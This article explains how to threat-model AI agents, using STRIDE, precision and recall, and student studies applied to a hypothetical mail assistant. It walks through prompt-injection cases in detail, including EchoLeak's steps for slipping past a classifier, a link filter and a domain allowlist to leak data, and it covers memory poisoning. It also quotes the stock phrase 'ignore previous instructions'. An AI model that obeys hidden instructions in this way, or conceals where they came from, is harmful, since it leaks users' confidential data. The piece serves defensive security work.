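# How much threat modelling is enough for a new AI agent?

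## What is a threat model of an AI agent, and how can it be too wide or too narrow?

A threat model is a written account of a system, what could go wrong with it, and what its makers will do about each problem. Software teams have used threat models for decades and now write them for AI agents. An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task by calling tools, reading the results and choosing its next action.

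When a new agent design arrives for security review, the reviewer usually gets a description of the agent and a list of threats, which are specific ways a person, an input or the system itself could cause harm. The reviewer can approve the list, send it back for more work, or tell the team to stop adding to it. Approving the list too early may let an agent ship with a vulnerability that nobody considered, while adding to it endlessly wastes weeks on attacks that cannot happen and sometimes leads the team to remove useful features. A threat model is under-inclusive if it omits threats that matter and over-inclusive if it covers threats that do not apply or do not matter, and the same threat model can be both.

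Reviewers have little guidance here. *MATRA* (2026), a threat-modelling framework for agents, says that practitioners lack a systematic way to turn known classes of threat into the concrete risks of one deployment. The *Threat Modeling HowTo* from GitLab, a software company, offers staff an AI tool that applies a 22-point checklist and can check whether a threat model is ready for security review, but it says the tool does not replace human judgement.

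### How text becomes a command

Five parts of an agent matter for security. The model produces text. The instructions are the developers' description of the job. Tools are functions that a surrounding program runs for the model, such as a search. Memory is whatever the program stores in one session and gives the model in a later one. Permissions determine what the tools may access.

The program joins the instructions, the user's request and any stored notes into one long text and passes it to the model. If the model's output names a tool, the program runs that tool, appends the result to the text and calls the model again, repeating this until the model produces a final answer. *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security* (Baek, Abuadbba and colleagues, 2026) describes how this loop affects an attack. With a plain chatbot, many failures go no further than a bad answer unless somebody acts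 on it. In an agent, a hostile input can change a decision, the decision can change the memory or trigger a tool, and the altered state later becomes new input.

Language models are vulnerable to prompt injection because they don't separate instructions from data, as David C explained in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025. If programmers write database queries properly, nothing that a visitor types into a web form can run as a command. A language model, however, predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) from all the text so far, whoever wrote it. Developers can label untrusted passages or train the model to give the developers' instructions priority, which lowers the odds of an attack working but doesn't create a hard boundary. David C thinks there is a good chance that nobody will ever fix this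 flaw as thoroughly as programmers can fix the one in databases.

In indirect prompt injection, an attacker with no access to the agent exploits the weakness by planting instructions in content that the agent will read. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an attack that the company's own automated attacker found while testing a browser agent. The attacker put an email in a user's inbox with instructions to send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive. When the user later asked the agent to draft an out-of-office reply, the agent came across the email and sent the resignation letter instead of writing the reply.

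### From a drawing to a list of threats

Much threat modelling today follows four questions that Adam Shostack, formerly of Microsoft, refined between 2006 and 2014. Shostack (2024), in *Understanding The Four-Question Framework for Threat Modeling*, defends the wording of each. The first, "What are we working on?", uses "working on" rather than "building" so that a team examines the part it can still change instead of reopening the whole product. The second, "What can go wrong?", avoids the word "threat", which specialists like to argue about. The third, "What are we going to do about it?", allows for answers other than a fix, since a team can mitigate, eliminate, accept or transfer a risk. The last is "Did we do a good job?", which Braiterman, Shostack and colleagues soften to "good enough" in the *Threat Modeling Manifesto*. Shostack takes this question to ask both whether the work was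 effective, which it isn't if the threat model is too narrow, and whether it was efficient, which it isn't if the model is too wide.

STRIDE is a checklist for the question of what can go wrong. The letters stand for six kinds of threat, and Microsoft's *Threat Modeling from the Front Lines* (2012) has a plain meaning for each:

- Spoofing: posing as someone or something else.
- Tampering: changing something without authority.
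- Repudiation: disowning an action afterwards.
- Information disclosure: viewing something without authority.
- Denial of service: degrading a service.
- Elevation of privilege: gaining abilities beyond those granted.

The analysis starts with a data-flow diagram, a drawing of the system's parts and the data that moves between them. *Threat Modeling*, a 2006 Microsoft article by Hernan, Lambert and colleagues, builds the diagram from processes (running programs), data stores, data flows and "interactors", which are the people and outside services at the edges. The team then marks trust boundaries with dotted lines. A trust boundary lies between two components when one does not trust the other, and Microsoft's *Threat modeling once again* always places one between parts that run at different privilege levels.

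Next, the team lists the threats to each element. All six STRIDE categories apply to a process. Tampering, information disclosure and denial of service apply to data stores and data flows, while spoofing and repudiation apply to interactors. Microsoft's *Security Briefs* recommends a looser routine of brainstorming first, using STRIDE when ideas run out, and not discussing fixes during the session. Afterwards, the team decides what to do about each threat. If many threats affect one part, that part may need a new design.

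The method is older than language models. In *PHANTOM-B*, Shostack (2026) argues that the diagrams need no new symbols for language models and that STRIDE still applies to the whole system. Shostack adds a checklist of eight threats, starting with prompt injection, for the parts that call a language model.

A real case suggests why the addition is worth having. In *Emerging Challenges in Threat Modeling for GenAI-Augmented Systems*, Díaz Ferreyra, Kumar and colleagues (2026) applied three AI-specific methods to a small company's system that reads customers' emails and writes market reports. One method, built on STRIDE, produced nothing that the researchers could match to prompt injection, although the system takes in text from outsiders. Another devoted one of its three main headings to attacks on the model, which mattered little to a company that rents its model. A single case is not enough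 to rank the methods, but one was too narrow for this system and another too wide.

### A mail assistant and its first draft

A hypothetical mail assistant for a company's staff can read the user's mail, search company documents, write notes, read notes from earlier sessions, and send mail. The company rents the model from an outside provider. The document search is read-only and runs under a service account (a login that belongs to the software), which can open more files than most employees can.

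The diagram has two processes, the assistant program and the model. (The provider runs the model, but the team draws it as a process so that all six kinds of threat apply to it.) There is one data store, for the notes. At the edges stand the user, the company's mail server and the document search service. Ten data flows connect all this, in pairs:

- The user sends a request and gets an answer.
- Mail comes in from the server and goes out through it.
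- A query goes to the document search and results come back.
- Notes go into the store and come out again.
- The program sends the assembled text to the model, which returns the next action.

Hernan and colleagues warn against data with no stated source, so the team also writes down who can put text into each source. Anyone who knows the address can send text to the mail server, and any employee who can save a file can add text to the documents.

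The team draws trust boundaries between the program and the mail server, the document search, the rented model and the user. It leaves the notes on the trusted side because only the assistant writes them. Hernan and colleagues faced the same choice over a flow that stayed inside the trusted zone of their example system. They wrote that a strict theorist would ignore such a flow, while a practitioner would reply that anything can fail. They gave priority to the exposed flows but left some effort for the sheltered one.

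The drawing also makes the design look safer than it is. It shows a dotted line between incoming mail and the program, but the program then pastes each email into the same text as the developers' instructions, with no such boundary between them. Microsoft's *Complete AI threat modeling* describes how models can interpret ordinary language as "executable intent", which blurs the distinction between the paths for data and for control.

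The STRIDE chart gives 51 pairs of element and threat for this small diagram: 12 for the processes, 3 for the notes, 30 for the flows and 6 for the outside parties. The email system that Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues studied had 10 processes, 7 stores, 27 flows and 2 outside parties, which makes 166 pairs. Few teams would write up every pair, so a first draft is usually a selection. The mail assistant's team lists eight entries.

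| No. | Threat | STRIDE kind |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | An outsider sends mail under a colleague's name, and the assistant acts on it as the colleague's request. | Spoofing |
| 2 | Instructions hidden in an email make the assistant search for confidential documents and send them to the attacker. | Information disclosure |
| 3 | Instructions hidden in an email make the assistant rewrite or delete company documents. | Tampering |
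| 4 | The assistant sends a damaging message, and the logs cannot show whether the user asked for it. | Repudiation |
| 5 | With no attacker involved, the assistant quotes a confidential document in a reply to a customer. | Information disclosure |
| 6 | Someone floods the inbox with very long messages, and the assistant stalls or runs up a large bill. | Denial of service |
| 7 | The assistant searches with wider rights than its user, who can then read closed files such as salary records. | Elevation of privilege |
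| 8 | An outsider copies the model's weights, the numbers that training produced, from the company's servers. | Information disclosure |

Entry 2 has the most evidence behind it. Mascellino (2026), in *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails*, reported that in October 2026 the security firm Barracuda described phishing emails that combined a password-protected attachment for the recipient with hidden text for the recipient's AI assistant. The hidden text could make the assistant's summary present the message as genuine or urgent. Barracuda did not say how widespread the campaign was. Then on December 3 researchers at Cato AI Labs disclosed three ways to make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak confidential data through an email that the user never opened. Microsoft has patched all three, and Cato knows of no affected customers, according to Faisal (2026), in *An Unread Email Could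 Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief*. So the attack works on real products, and closely related attacks are being tried on real inboxes, but neither report gives a rate.

Entry 2 arises from the combination of reading mail, searching documents and sending replies, each of which users want the assistant to do. Hernan and colleagues noted that threats often appear only when systems are combined into larger ones, which is a reason to look at the five actions together as well as one by one.

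### Precision and recall

Two fractions describe the quality of such a list. Let TP (true positives) be the number of listed threats that are valid, FP (false positives) the number of listed threats that are not, and FN (false negatives) the number of valid threats that the list lacks. Then:

precision = TP / (TP + FP)

recall = TP / (TP + FN)

Suppose a reviewer checks the eight entries against the design. Entry 3 is invalid because the document search cannot write, and entry 8 is invalid because the weights are only on the provider's machines. The other six are valid, so precision is 6/8, or 0.75. Suppose we also knew every valid threat, and there were ten. The draft includes six of them, so its recall is 6/10, or 0.6. If the team then pads the draft with eight more entries from a public checklist, and two of those are valid and new, recall rises to 8/10 but precision drops to 8/16.

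A reviewer can work out a draft threat model's precision, the share of its listed threats that are valid, from the draft and the agent's design. Recall is the share of all valid threats that the draft lists, so measuring it requires a complete list of valid threats, which no one has. If a draft lists 6 of the 10 known valid threats and a colleague finds two more next month, its recall falls from 0.6 to 0.5 even though the draft hasn't changed.

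Hernan and colleagues wrote in 2006 that there was no well-established way to measure the quality of a threat model. Their own analysis of a sales-reporting system illustrates the problem. After going through the system's flows, stores and processes, they used a prepared set of questions and found a simple attack that the whole discussion had missed, in which a salesperson could submit the same sales twice and win a holiday.

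Twenty years on, Adamov, Fucci and colleagues (2026), in *Validating Threat Modeling Results with the Help of Vulnerable Test Applications*, still find completeness hard to judge. An expert who writes the reference list may miss threats, disagree with other experts or work at a different level of detail, and in theory the number of valid threats has no upper limit. Their way round this is to use applications that other developers had deliberately filled with flaws, 7 in one and 63 in the other. They gave threat-modelling tools only the diagrams and descriptions, and then computed:

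coverage = known flaws that at least one listed threat describes / all known flaws

Microsoft's widely used tool covered 39 of the 70. Coverage is the share of known flaws that a threat model identifies, so irrelevant entries don't lower it. The mail assistant's team can't measure it directly, because their agent is still a design and has no known flaws to count.

### A complete list and a proportionate response

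Precision and recall describe the list of threats. Whether the response to each threat is proportionate is a separate question, though the two are easy to confuse. A team that leaves out entry 5 because the fix looks expensive has accepted a risk but made the decision look like an omission. The opposite mistake is to call a long list over-engineered when most of its entries end in one line that accepts the risk and gives the reason. Shostack counts such lines as a useful result because a team may learn what it is not going to do and why.

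David C suggests sizing the response by assuming that the attacker has direct access to the agent's tools and asking what the worst outcome would be. For entry 2, the attacker could send every document that the service account can open to any address. A filter that blocks phrases like "ignore previous instructions" is far too weak to prevent this, because an attacker can keep rewording the attack. For entry 6, the worst outcome may be a morning's delay and a bill, so a spending cap is probably enough.

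Stronger measures against entry 2 have greater drawbacks. The user could approve every outgoing message, but Microsoft warns that such controls add development work, slow responses and require continuing human review, and an assistant that stops to ask before each routine reply is much less useful. David C also passes on a rule from an online exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista that when a model processes text from some party, its privileges drop to that party's level. Under this rule the assistant could summarise a stranger's email but could not search company documents or send mail while doing so. This would prevent the worst of entry 2, but the assistant could no longer look up an answer and reply to a customer by itself. Whatever measures are chosen, some risk will remain, which is called residual risk. David C suggests that a system that cannot tolerate this risk may be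 a poor place to use a language model.

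## How many real threats do people miss, and how many do they invent?

To estimate what share of real threats people find, researchers list the threats to one system themselves and compare several teams' threat models with that list. In the most complete study of this kind, most teams invented few threats but missed well over half of the real ones.

### Students and a newspaper system

*A descriptive study of Microsoft's threat modeling technique* (Scandariato, Wuyts and Joosen, 2015) reports on 57 master's students in computer science who applied STRIDE to a digital publishing system. Journalists and editors use the system to prepare a newspaper's online edition, where advertisers place ads and which subscribers read. The students had about 50 pages of documentation, three lectures and a four-hour laboratory session, then about ten days to finish at home. In the first two years, 41 students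 in ten teams analysed a version with no security controls. In the third year, 16 students in four teams added controls on who could log in and what each user could do before analysing the system.

Each team drew a data-flow diagram and worked through a catalogue of 12 "threat trees" from a 2006 Microsoft textbook. A threat tree starts with a general threat, such as spoofing, and branches into specific ways of carrying it out. The endpoints of the branches are the catalogue's entries. Each team wrote a short scenario for every threat it found.

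Two of the researchers then marked the reports independently. They accepted a threat as valid if it matched a catalogue entry, could occur under the system's stated assumptions, and had a realistic description. In the first two years they disagreed on fewer than 4% of the 260 threats and settled those cases by discussion.

Average precision was 0.81 and average recall was 0.36. A typical report listed 21 valid threats and 5 wrong ones, and missed about 39 other valid threats. The researchers had set 0.8 as the standard for both measures. Precision exceeded it, but not by a statistically significant margin, and recall was less than half of it. The third year's results were similar, with precision of 0.76 and recall of 0.31.

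### What counted as a missed threat

The recall of 0.36 depends heavily on how the researchers counted misses. They first worked out how many threats a team would list if it applied every relevant catalogue entry to every part of its diagram. The diagrams had 14 parts on average, and the exhaustive lists would have averaged 214 threats. Teams found 1.8 valid threats per hour of searching, or 0.9 per hour including write-up time. At the faster rate, one analyst would need up to 7 working days for the smallest diagram and up to 26 for the largest.

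STRIDE's documentation allows teams to analyse one of several similar parts and apply the result to the rest, a shortcut called reduction. Scandariato and colleagues therefore counted a threat as missed only if a catalogue entry applied to the system and the team's report had no example of it anywhere. For most teams, about 60 entries applied.

For instance, the mail assistant has ten data flows. Under this rule, one threat about eavesdropping on the link to the mail server would cover eavesdropping on all ten. If the draft listed no eavesdropping threat, that would count as one miss instead of ten.

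This way of counting is generous in one respect. 21 valid threats would be about a tenth of the total on the exhaustive lists, and a team gets full credit for an example on a harmless flow even if the same attack would be serious on a different one.

The 64% miss rate is harsh in one respect, because it gives every threat in the catalogue the same weight. The catalogue has as many as 20 entries for denial of service, and teams missed almost three times as many of these as they found. Some may have been trivial. The researchers did not rate the threats by risk, so the figure does not show how much of the danger the teams missed.

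The catalogue also determines which threats count as found or missed. Listing a real threat that wasn't in the catalogue would have lowered a team's precision, while missing that threat would not have affected its score.

### Ten teams compared

The ten teams from the first two years produced very different lists of threats. The precision and recall in this table are calculated from the counts Scandariato and colleagues published for each team.

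| Team | Parts in diagram | Valid | Wrong | Missed | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 7 | 53 | 15 | 2 | 0.78 | 0.96 |
| 6 | 10 | 38 | 5 | 22 | 0.88 | 0.63 |
| 4 | 23 | 22 | 6 | 38 | 0.79 | 0.37 |
| 1 | 11 | 18 | 3 | 44 | 0.86 | 0.29 |
| 8 | 13 | 16 | 1 | 44 | 0.94 | 0.27 |
| 3 | 26 | 15 | 4 | 45 | 0.79 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 10 | 15 | 2 | 45 | 0.88 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 10 | 13 | 2 | 47 | 0.87 | 0.22 |
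| 7 | 23 | 13 | 4 | 48 | 0.76 | 0.21 |
| 10 | 10 | 8 | 7 | 52 | 0.53 | 0.13 |

Team 8 listed 17 threats with only one error, but missed 44 of the 60 that applied. A reviewer who checked only the listed threats would not notice the omissions. Team 9 listed four times as many threats, and although 15 were wrong, its precision was close to the average. A reviewer given team 9's list instead of team 8's would have to strike out 14 more wrong threats but would gain 37 valid ones. These additions were much more useful than those in the mail assistant example, where six of the eight added entries were useless.

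Nor is a short list necessarily a careful selection. Team 10 wrote down only 15 threats, almost half of them wrong, and missed 52.

Team 9 raises the mean recall considerably; the mean for the other nine teams is 0.29. Team 9 had the smallest diagram, which may have helped. But four teams with ten-part diagrams had recalls from 0.13 to 0.63, and the researchers found no correlation between diagram size and the number of valid threats.

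Repudiation was the hardest category, with about as many wrong threats as valid ones. Many of the wrong threats were too vague to assess, and others ignored the stated assumptions about the system. For the mail assistant, "a user denies sending a message" would probably be too vague. Entry 4 in the draft is better because it specifies that the logs cannot show whether the user asked for the message.

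The researchers looked closely at information disclosure and denial of service, where teams missed the most threats, and found no particular threat that teams kept forgetting. If every team had forgotten the same one, an extra question in the training would have fixed the problem. Instead, the teams seemed overwhelmed by the number of entries.

Even so, the exercise was useful. Before the third-year teams applied STRIDE, the researchers asked them to write requirements for authentication (checking that users are who they say they are). All four teams assumed that some form of it already existed. After the STRIDE analysis, they asked for passwords that are hard to guess, sessions that expire and protected transmission of login details. Four teams under loosely controlled conditions provide only weak evidence, but the results suggest that a list that misses many threats can still improve a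 design.

### Hours, difficulty and confidence

Two weeks of work on a threat model is weak evidence that its list of threats is complete. In the first two years the teams spent 25 person-hours on average, and the hours a team spent did not predict how many valid threats it found. The third-year teams spent almost three times as long and had slightly lower recall, although their diagrams were also more than three times as large. Ten teams are too few to reveal a modest benefit from extra time, so more time may still help.

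The students' difficulty ratings were more informative. On average, they rated drawing the diagram as easy and finding the threats as of normal difficulty. Teams that rated finding threats as harder tended to find more valid ones, with a rank correlation of 0.81. Scandariato and colleagues suggest that awareness of the real difficulty leads to better results. Teams that searched thoroughly could also have rated the task as harder because they discovered how much there was to find.

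The researchers concluded from the questionnaire, and from conversations at the final exams, that the students did not realise how many threats they had missed. This evidence is indirect because the questionnaire covered difficulty and did not have students estimate what share of the threats they had found. The researchers recommended asking this directly in a later study. *Human Aspect of Threat Analysis* (Tuma and Mbaka, 2022) describes a planned experiment in which participants would rate their own precision and recall on a five-point scale, but it reports no results.

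Working developers can also be confident in a method they know is incomplete. Kaur, Powers and colleagues (2025), in *Threat modeling is very formal, it’s very technical*, interviewed 25 developers of open-source software. Almost all worked informally and thought about threats when a feature seemed to call for it. One said, "I don't actively look [for threats]. It's mostly common sense." Some started from familiar defences, and a few of these never asked which threats the defences were meant to stop.

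About half of the developers considered their informal practice sufficient, though they knew it might not cover every threat. This could be overconfidence, but Kaur and colleagues did not measure what the developers had missed. A volunteer with a small project may also have good reason to accept a known gap. The sample probably makes open-source practice look better than it is, since the researchers favoured security-related projects and excluded developers who never thought about threats.

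People can follow a formal method and still be falsely confident. One developer in the study had seen people use frameworks "to fool themselves into thinking they're secure" because they had ticked every box. Kaur and colleagues also counted vulnerabilities in 32 of the participants' projects and found no clear relationship between the number of vulnerabilities and the method used. The three projects with more structured processes had 0, 2 and 95 vulnerabilities. Most of the informal projects had none or one, though some had more than 30. The projects differed too much in size and purpose for us to judge from these counts which method works better.

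### Wrong threats and unfinished ones

In other experiments, far more of the reported threats were wrong. Mbaka and Tuma (2022), in *A replication of a controlled experiment with two STRIDE variants*, gave 45 master's students, most of them working in pairs, about two hours to analyse a home monitoring system. Twelve teams went through the diagram part by part and had an average precision of 0.40. Ten teams went through it interaction by interaction, such as a device exchanging a command with the central unit, and averaged 0.43. Teams in the original experiment, by Tuma and Scandariato, averaged 0.62 and 0.58, but they had more members and about twice as long. Mbaka and Tuma did not measure recall.

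The marking rules explain part of the low precision. Mbaka and Tuma counted a threat as wrong if it lacked a description or an assumption, even if the students had chosen the right part of the system and the right STRIDE category. At least one team in each group handed in many threats without these details. One team listed 70 threats, and the 63 that counted as wrong were almost half of all the wrong threats in its group. But leaving that team out raises the group's average precision only to about 0.44. Two other teams produced no valid threats.

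So a low score can mean that people invented threats or that they didn't finish writing them down, and a reviewer should treat these cases differently. Entry 8 in the mail assistant's draft, the theft of the model's weights, is false, so the reviewer can delete it. If an entry just read "tampering, outgoing mail", a reviewer couldn't judge it until someone explained who could change a message and how, and deleting it before then could remove a real threat.

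People also make mistakes when they only have to check threats that someone else has written. *Usefulness of data flow diagrams and large language models* (Mbaka and Tuma, 2024) describes a pilot in which 41 students each judged 20 ready-made threats to two common programming tasks, half of them real and half bogus. Students with neither a diagram nor advice from a language model accepted an average of 7.4 of the 10 real threats and 3.1 of the 10 bogus ones. Students with access to a model accepted more of both. Reviewers who made errors at the rate of the unaided students would remove about a quarter of the real threats from a draft.

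Whether a threat is bogus can also depend on a setting. In one of the pilot's bogus threats, an outsider with no privileges submits code to a project on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. The researchers rejected this threat because project owners can switch on rules that block such changes, but they did not say in the accompanying description whether the owner had done so. Similarly, entry 3 in the mail assistant's draft would become valid if a developer gave the read-only search service permission to write.

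### Do professionals do better?

Most of these figures come from students, who may be worse than professionals at finding threats. Scandariato and colleagues did give their students more training than was usual at Microsoft, where most practitioners reportedly had no more than two hours. Half of the students' course grade also depended heavily on the projects. But the students lacked years of experience with real attacks and with the system they were analysing.

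The few studies of professionals suggest that they invent fewer threats. Mbaka and Tuma note that studies with experts tend to report very high accuracy, including one with 25 practitioners. Tuma, Sandberg and colleagues (2019), in *Finding Security Threats That Matter*, observed seven people from the car industry, in two teams, as they analysed a phone app that updates the software in vehicles. Each team had six hours. The researchers did not mark any of the threats as wrong, but they found about half of the 27 threats from the team using ordinary STRIDE too thin to assess. (The other team, which considered risks before threats, found twice as many high-priority ones.)

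A workshop of seven people at one company is too small to establish whether professionals' threat lists are generally accurate, and an accurate list can still be incomplete. In the student study, Team 8 had a precision of 0.94 but missed nearly three-quarters of the applicable entries. A professional team's list could have the same fault, and reviewers have no good measurement to rule it out.

### From ordinary software to AI agents

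No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have measured how complete people's threat models of AI agents are. The closest evidence comes from studies of slightly different questions.

For *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks*, Thurner, Jost and colleagues (2026) interviewed 25 people who work in security operations centres, the teams that watch an organisation's systems for attacks. Each participant sketched a way to use a language model in their work, argued against their own design, and then assessed five risks the researchers gave them, such as made-up information and leaks of private data. The researchers deliberately left out attack techniques such as prompt injection, but participants kept bringing them up. Experienced defenders evidently know about prompt injection, the best-known attack on agents. But the study did not check whether anyone's list of threats was complete, and knowing about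 prompt injection is much easier than working out everything it could do in a particular design.

A second study, *Are You Sure?* (2026), tested whether 303 people would notice deception carried out through an AI agent. Only 2.7% correctly identified it, and experts in the subject area were more susceptible than other participants. Noticing an attack while using an agent is a different task from listing possible attacks on a system shown in a drawing, so the 2.7% figure doesn't measure recall. But the finding about experts is a reason not to assume that expertise in a field protects people from errors about agents.

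Adamov and colleagues ran Microsoft's STRIDE-based tool on a test banking application with an AI customer-support feature. The tool covered every known flaw in how the application managed login sessions and in the part that runs in the customer's browser, but it missed all ten flaws in the AI feature. It can only identify threats that its fixed library covers. People can think of others, but a team that works strictly from an old catalogue may miss the same kinds of flaws.

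The scoring in the student study would have hidden such a gap. The catalogue dates from 2006, long before anyone worried about indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something a language model reads, such as an email. Unless the markers had stretched an old entry to fit, they would have counted this threat as an error if a team listed it, and would not have penalised a team for leaving it out.

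For these reasons, 0.36 is a poor estimate of recall for any particular agent. The mail assistant's draft has six valid entries. If its recall were 0.36, it would be missing 11 of about 17 valid threats. At team 9's recall it would be essentially complete, and at team 10's it would be missing 39 of 45. The reviewer can't tell from the draft which of these is closest to the truth.

The reviewer can still borrow Scandariato and colleagues' marking method by going through a catalogue, noting each applicable entry for which the draft has no example, and asking the team for either an example or a reason to leave the entry out. For the mail assistant, the catalogue would have to include threats specific to agents.

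## What do first drafts for AI agents tend to leave out?

Judging by security architects' reports and published attacks, first drafts often leave out nine kinds of threat that agents add to the old catalogue entries, although nobody seems to have counted how often each is missing. EchoLeak, an attack that got past the defences of a company with a large security staff, combined several of the nine.

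### EchoLeak, step by step

EchoLeak was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers employees' questions using their mail, files and chat history. An outsider could make Copilot leak confidential data by sending a single email, without anyone clicking on anything. Aim Labs, the research arm of a security company, found the flaw in January 2025. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) reports that Microsoft fixed it in May, published an advisory in June and said it had no evidence of real attacks.

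Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, gives Aim Labs' own account of the attack:

1. The attacker sends the email. Microsoft had a classifier to catch messages with instructions for Copilot, so the researchers addressed their instructions to the human recipient and never mentioned AI. The classifier let the email through.
2. Copilot retrieves the email. It fetches material related to the user's question, so the researchers wrote a long email with sections on onboarding, staff questions, leave and so on, and repeated the instructions in each. A question on any of these subjects could then bring the email in.
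3. The model follows the instructions. They tell it to take the most sensitive information in front of it, including internal files, and attach this to a web address on the attacker's server.
4. The address appears in Copilot's answer as a link. Microsoft's software removed outside links, but it recognised only the most common way of writing them in Markdown, the notation Copilot uses for formatting. The researchers used another valid way.
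5. The link becomes an image. A user has to click on a link, but a browser fetches an image as soon as it displays the answer.
6. The request gets past the browser's list of approved sites. One approved Microsoft Teams address would fetch any page named in a request, so Teams passed the data on to the attacker's server.

The email also asked its "recipient" never to refer to it, supposedly for compliance reasons, so Copilot's answer did not reveal where the instructions came from.

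*Threat modeling agentic AI* (Schneider, 2026) describes a hypothetical STRIDE review of an assistant like this. The mail intake passes because it has a login and limited access. Document retrieval passes because software filters what it fetches. The model passes because only authorised people can reach it, and the connections to tools pass because each one checks permissions. The review doesn't cover what a stranger's text could do when all four parts work as designed.

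A link filter that misses a valid way of writing links has an ordinary bug, and Ravia counts three separate vulnerabilities in the main attack. Schneider's talk slides, *Every Component Passed Review*, therefore go too far in saying that what went wrong "wasn't a bug". A careful reviewer could have found the filter's flaw without considering the rest of the system, but would probably have rated it as minor, since an outside link does little damage until something puts a secret in it.

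### Why drafts miss attacks like this

A checklist applied to each part of a system separately has no entry for an attack that passes through several parts. In the mail assistant's diagram, a similar attack would cross six of the ten data flows: incoming mail, the text sent to the model, the model's next action, the search query, the search results and the answer to the user. Each of the 51 entries in the STRIDE chart pairs a threat with a single element. Schneider recommends supplementing STRIDE by picking an entry point and following a hostile input through the model's planning, the tools, the memory and any other agents, asking at each step what happens if the defence fails. Schneider gives no measurement of how many more threats this finds.

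The diagram contributes to the problem because it shows all the text that the assistant program pastes together and sends to the model as a single arrow. A reviewer who sees only the arrow can't tell that an outsider may have written half of that text. The team can easily fix this by copying beside the arrow its list of sources and who can write to each.

Drafts also leave out threats because of assumptions. For *A descriptive study of assumptions in STRIDE security threat modeling*, Van Landuyt and Joosen (2021) collected 96 threat models of a service that delivers documents such as invoices and payslips. Master's students wrote 91 and experts wrote five. Each participant had two and a half hours and considered four of the six STRIDE categories. Together they recorded 682 threats and 640 assumptions, or nearly one assumption per threat.

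Most of the assumptions (59%) served to exclude threats. One participant wrote "Encryption keys are stored safely", which excludes every threat that begins with a stolen key. Participants stated the effect on the threat model for only about 30% of the assumptions. For the rest, such as "passwords are encrypted", the researchers had to infer it from context. The experts used an even larger share of their assumptions (28 of 38) to exclude threats, so this is probably not just a beginner's habit, though five experts are too few for a firm comparison.

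A team can't analyse everything, so it is often right to exclude threats, but some exclusions rest on bad assumptions. The researchers judged 39 of the students' 602 assumptions implausible, and 23 of the 91 students made at least one of these. One student assumed that delivery reports would be useless to an attacker, although the reports reveal who has received and read a document. The researchers called an assumption implausible only in clear cases, so the true number may be higher. They did not count the real threats that bad assumptions excluded, so we don't know how much of the low recall in student threat models comes from this cause.

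Van Landuyt and Joosen recommend recording both the assumption and its effect. The mail assistant's team left the notes on the trusted side of its diagram, so its record would read "Only the assistant writes the notes, so we list no tampering with them." A reviewer can then ask what the assistant bases its notes on and learn that it partly uses email from strangers.

### Nine additions to the mail assistant's draft

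These nine entries would extend the mail assistant's first draft:

| No. | Threat | What the first draft overlooked |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | Instructions hidden in a company document reach the model through a search result, and the assistant mails other documents to an attacker. | Hostile text in tool results |
| 10 | An email makes the assistant save a false note, and later sessions act on it. | Memory that carries a compromise forward |
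| 11 | A planted note adds an outside address when the user later mails confidential figures to a colleague. | Harmless steps that combine |
| 12 | A real colleague asks by mail for a document that the colleague may not open, and the assistant finds and sends it. | The user's authority put to work for someone else |
| 13 | After approval, an update to the search tool or the rented model changes what the assistant does. | Tools that change |
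| 14 | The assistant's answer contains a link or image whose address carries document text to an attacker. | Uncounted ways out |
| 15 | The user approves a harmful message because hundreds of earlier requests were routine. | Approvals that people stop reading |
| 16 | An email makes the assistant forward it to colleagues, whose own assistants do the same. | Trust between agents |
| 17 | With no attacker involved, the assistant relies on an old note and sends a confidential quote to someone who has left the client's company. | Misread goals and stale data |

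### Tool results and notes

The program adds every tool result to the text that the model reads, so anyone who can write to a tool's source can try to give the model instructions. Teams tend to remember this for email but forget it for their own company's documents. Entry 2 in the draft covers hidden instructions in an email, but search results can also include text from any employee who can save a file, or from an outsider whose attachment an employee saves.

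Schneider's slides cite PoisonedRAG, an experiment on systems that answer questions from a document collection. An attack that planted five documents among millions succeeded more than 90% of the time against a simple search method. More elaborate search methods weakened the attack but didn't stop it.

*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (Matsuoka, 2026) grades the evidence for attacks like these by whether they have worked in a laboratory, on a real product or in an actual incident. ShadowLeak, which combined hidden instructions with access to private data and an automatic outgoing request, worked on a real service in every reported test, but Matsuoka found no confirmed victims.

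Memory makes an attack last longer. If an email gets the assistant to save "copy this address on all invoice queries" as a note, deleting the email doesn't delete the note. The next session reads the instruction from the assistant's own memory, with nothing to show that a stranger wrote it. Matsuoka suggests recording where each memory came from and checking permission again when the agent acts on it.

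Researchers have planted lasting instructions in agents' memories in several laboratory experiments, but Matsuoka found no destructive outbreak that spread through the memory of a service in real use. A real attack has used a different kind of stored state, the settings files of coding agents and editors. In May 2026 a malicious program called Mini Shai-Hulud spread through about 323 software packages and wrote itself into those files, so it ran again at the start of each session, before the programmer had typed anything. The incident shows that attackers already use agents' stored files to survive a restart, but it isn't evidence that a model will obey a planted note, because ordinary code carried out the whole attack.

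The mail assistant's team also hasn't said whether each user gets a separate set of notes. If users share one set, a note from one person's mail on Tuesday can affect another person's session on Friday.

### Sequences and borrowed authority

In a post also titled *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’*, Willison (2025) describes a "lethal trifecta" of access to private data, exposure to malicious text and a way to send data out. An attacker can use this combination to steal private data from any system that has all three. Schneider recommends that no single agent session have all three.

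The mail assistant has all three in every session. Suppose the team splits it into one session that reads strangers' mail but cannot search or send, and another that searches and sends but never sees outside mail. Each session now passes the test, but if they share notes, the first can save an instruction that the second will follow, which is how entry 11 arises. The split works only if the second session treats the notes as untrusted text.

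Entry 12 can happen without hidden instructions. Security specialists call a program a confused deputy if it uses its own authority to do something for a person who lacks that authority. The draft's entry 7 covers a user who benefits from the search account's wide access, but not a third person who benefits by writing to the user. The email may be honest, from a colleague who wants the salary figures and doesn't know they are restricted. One defence is Willison and Bista's rule, which would limit the assistant to the colleague's privileges.

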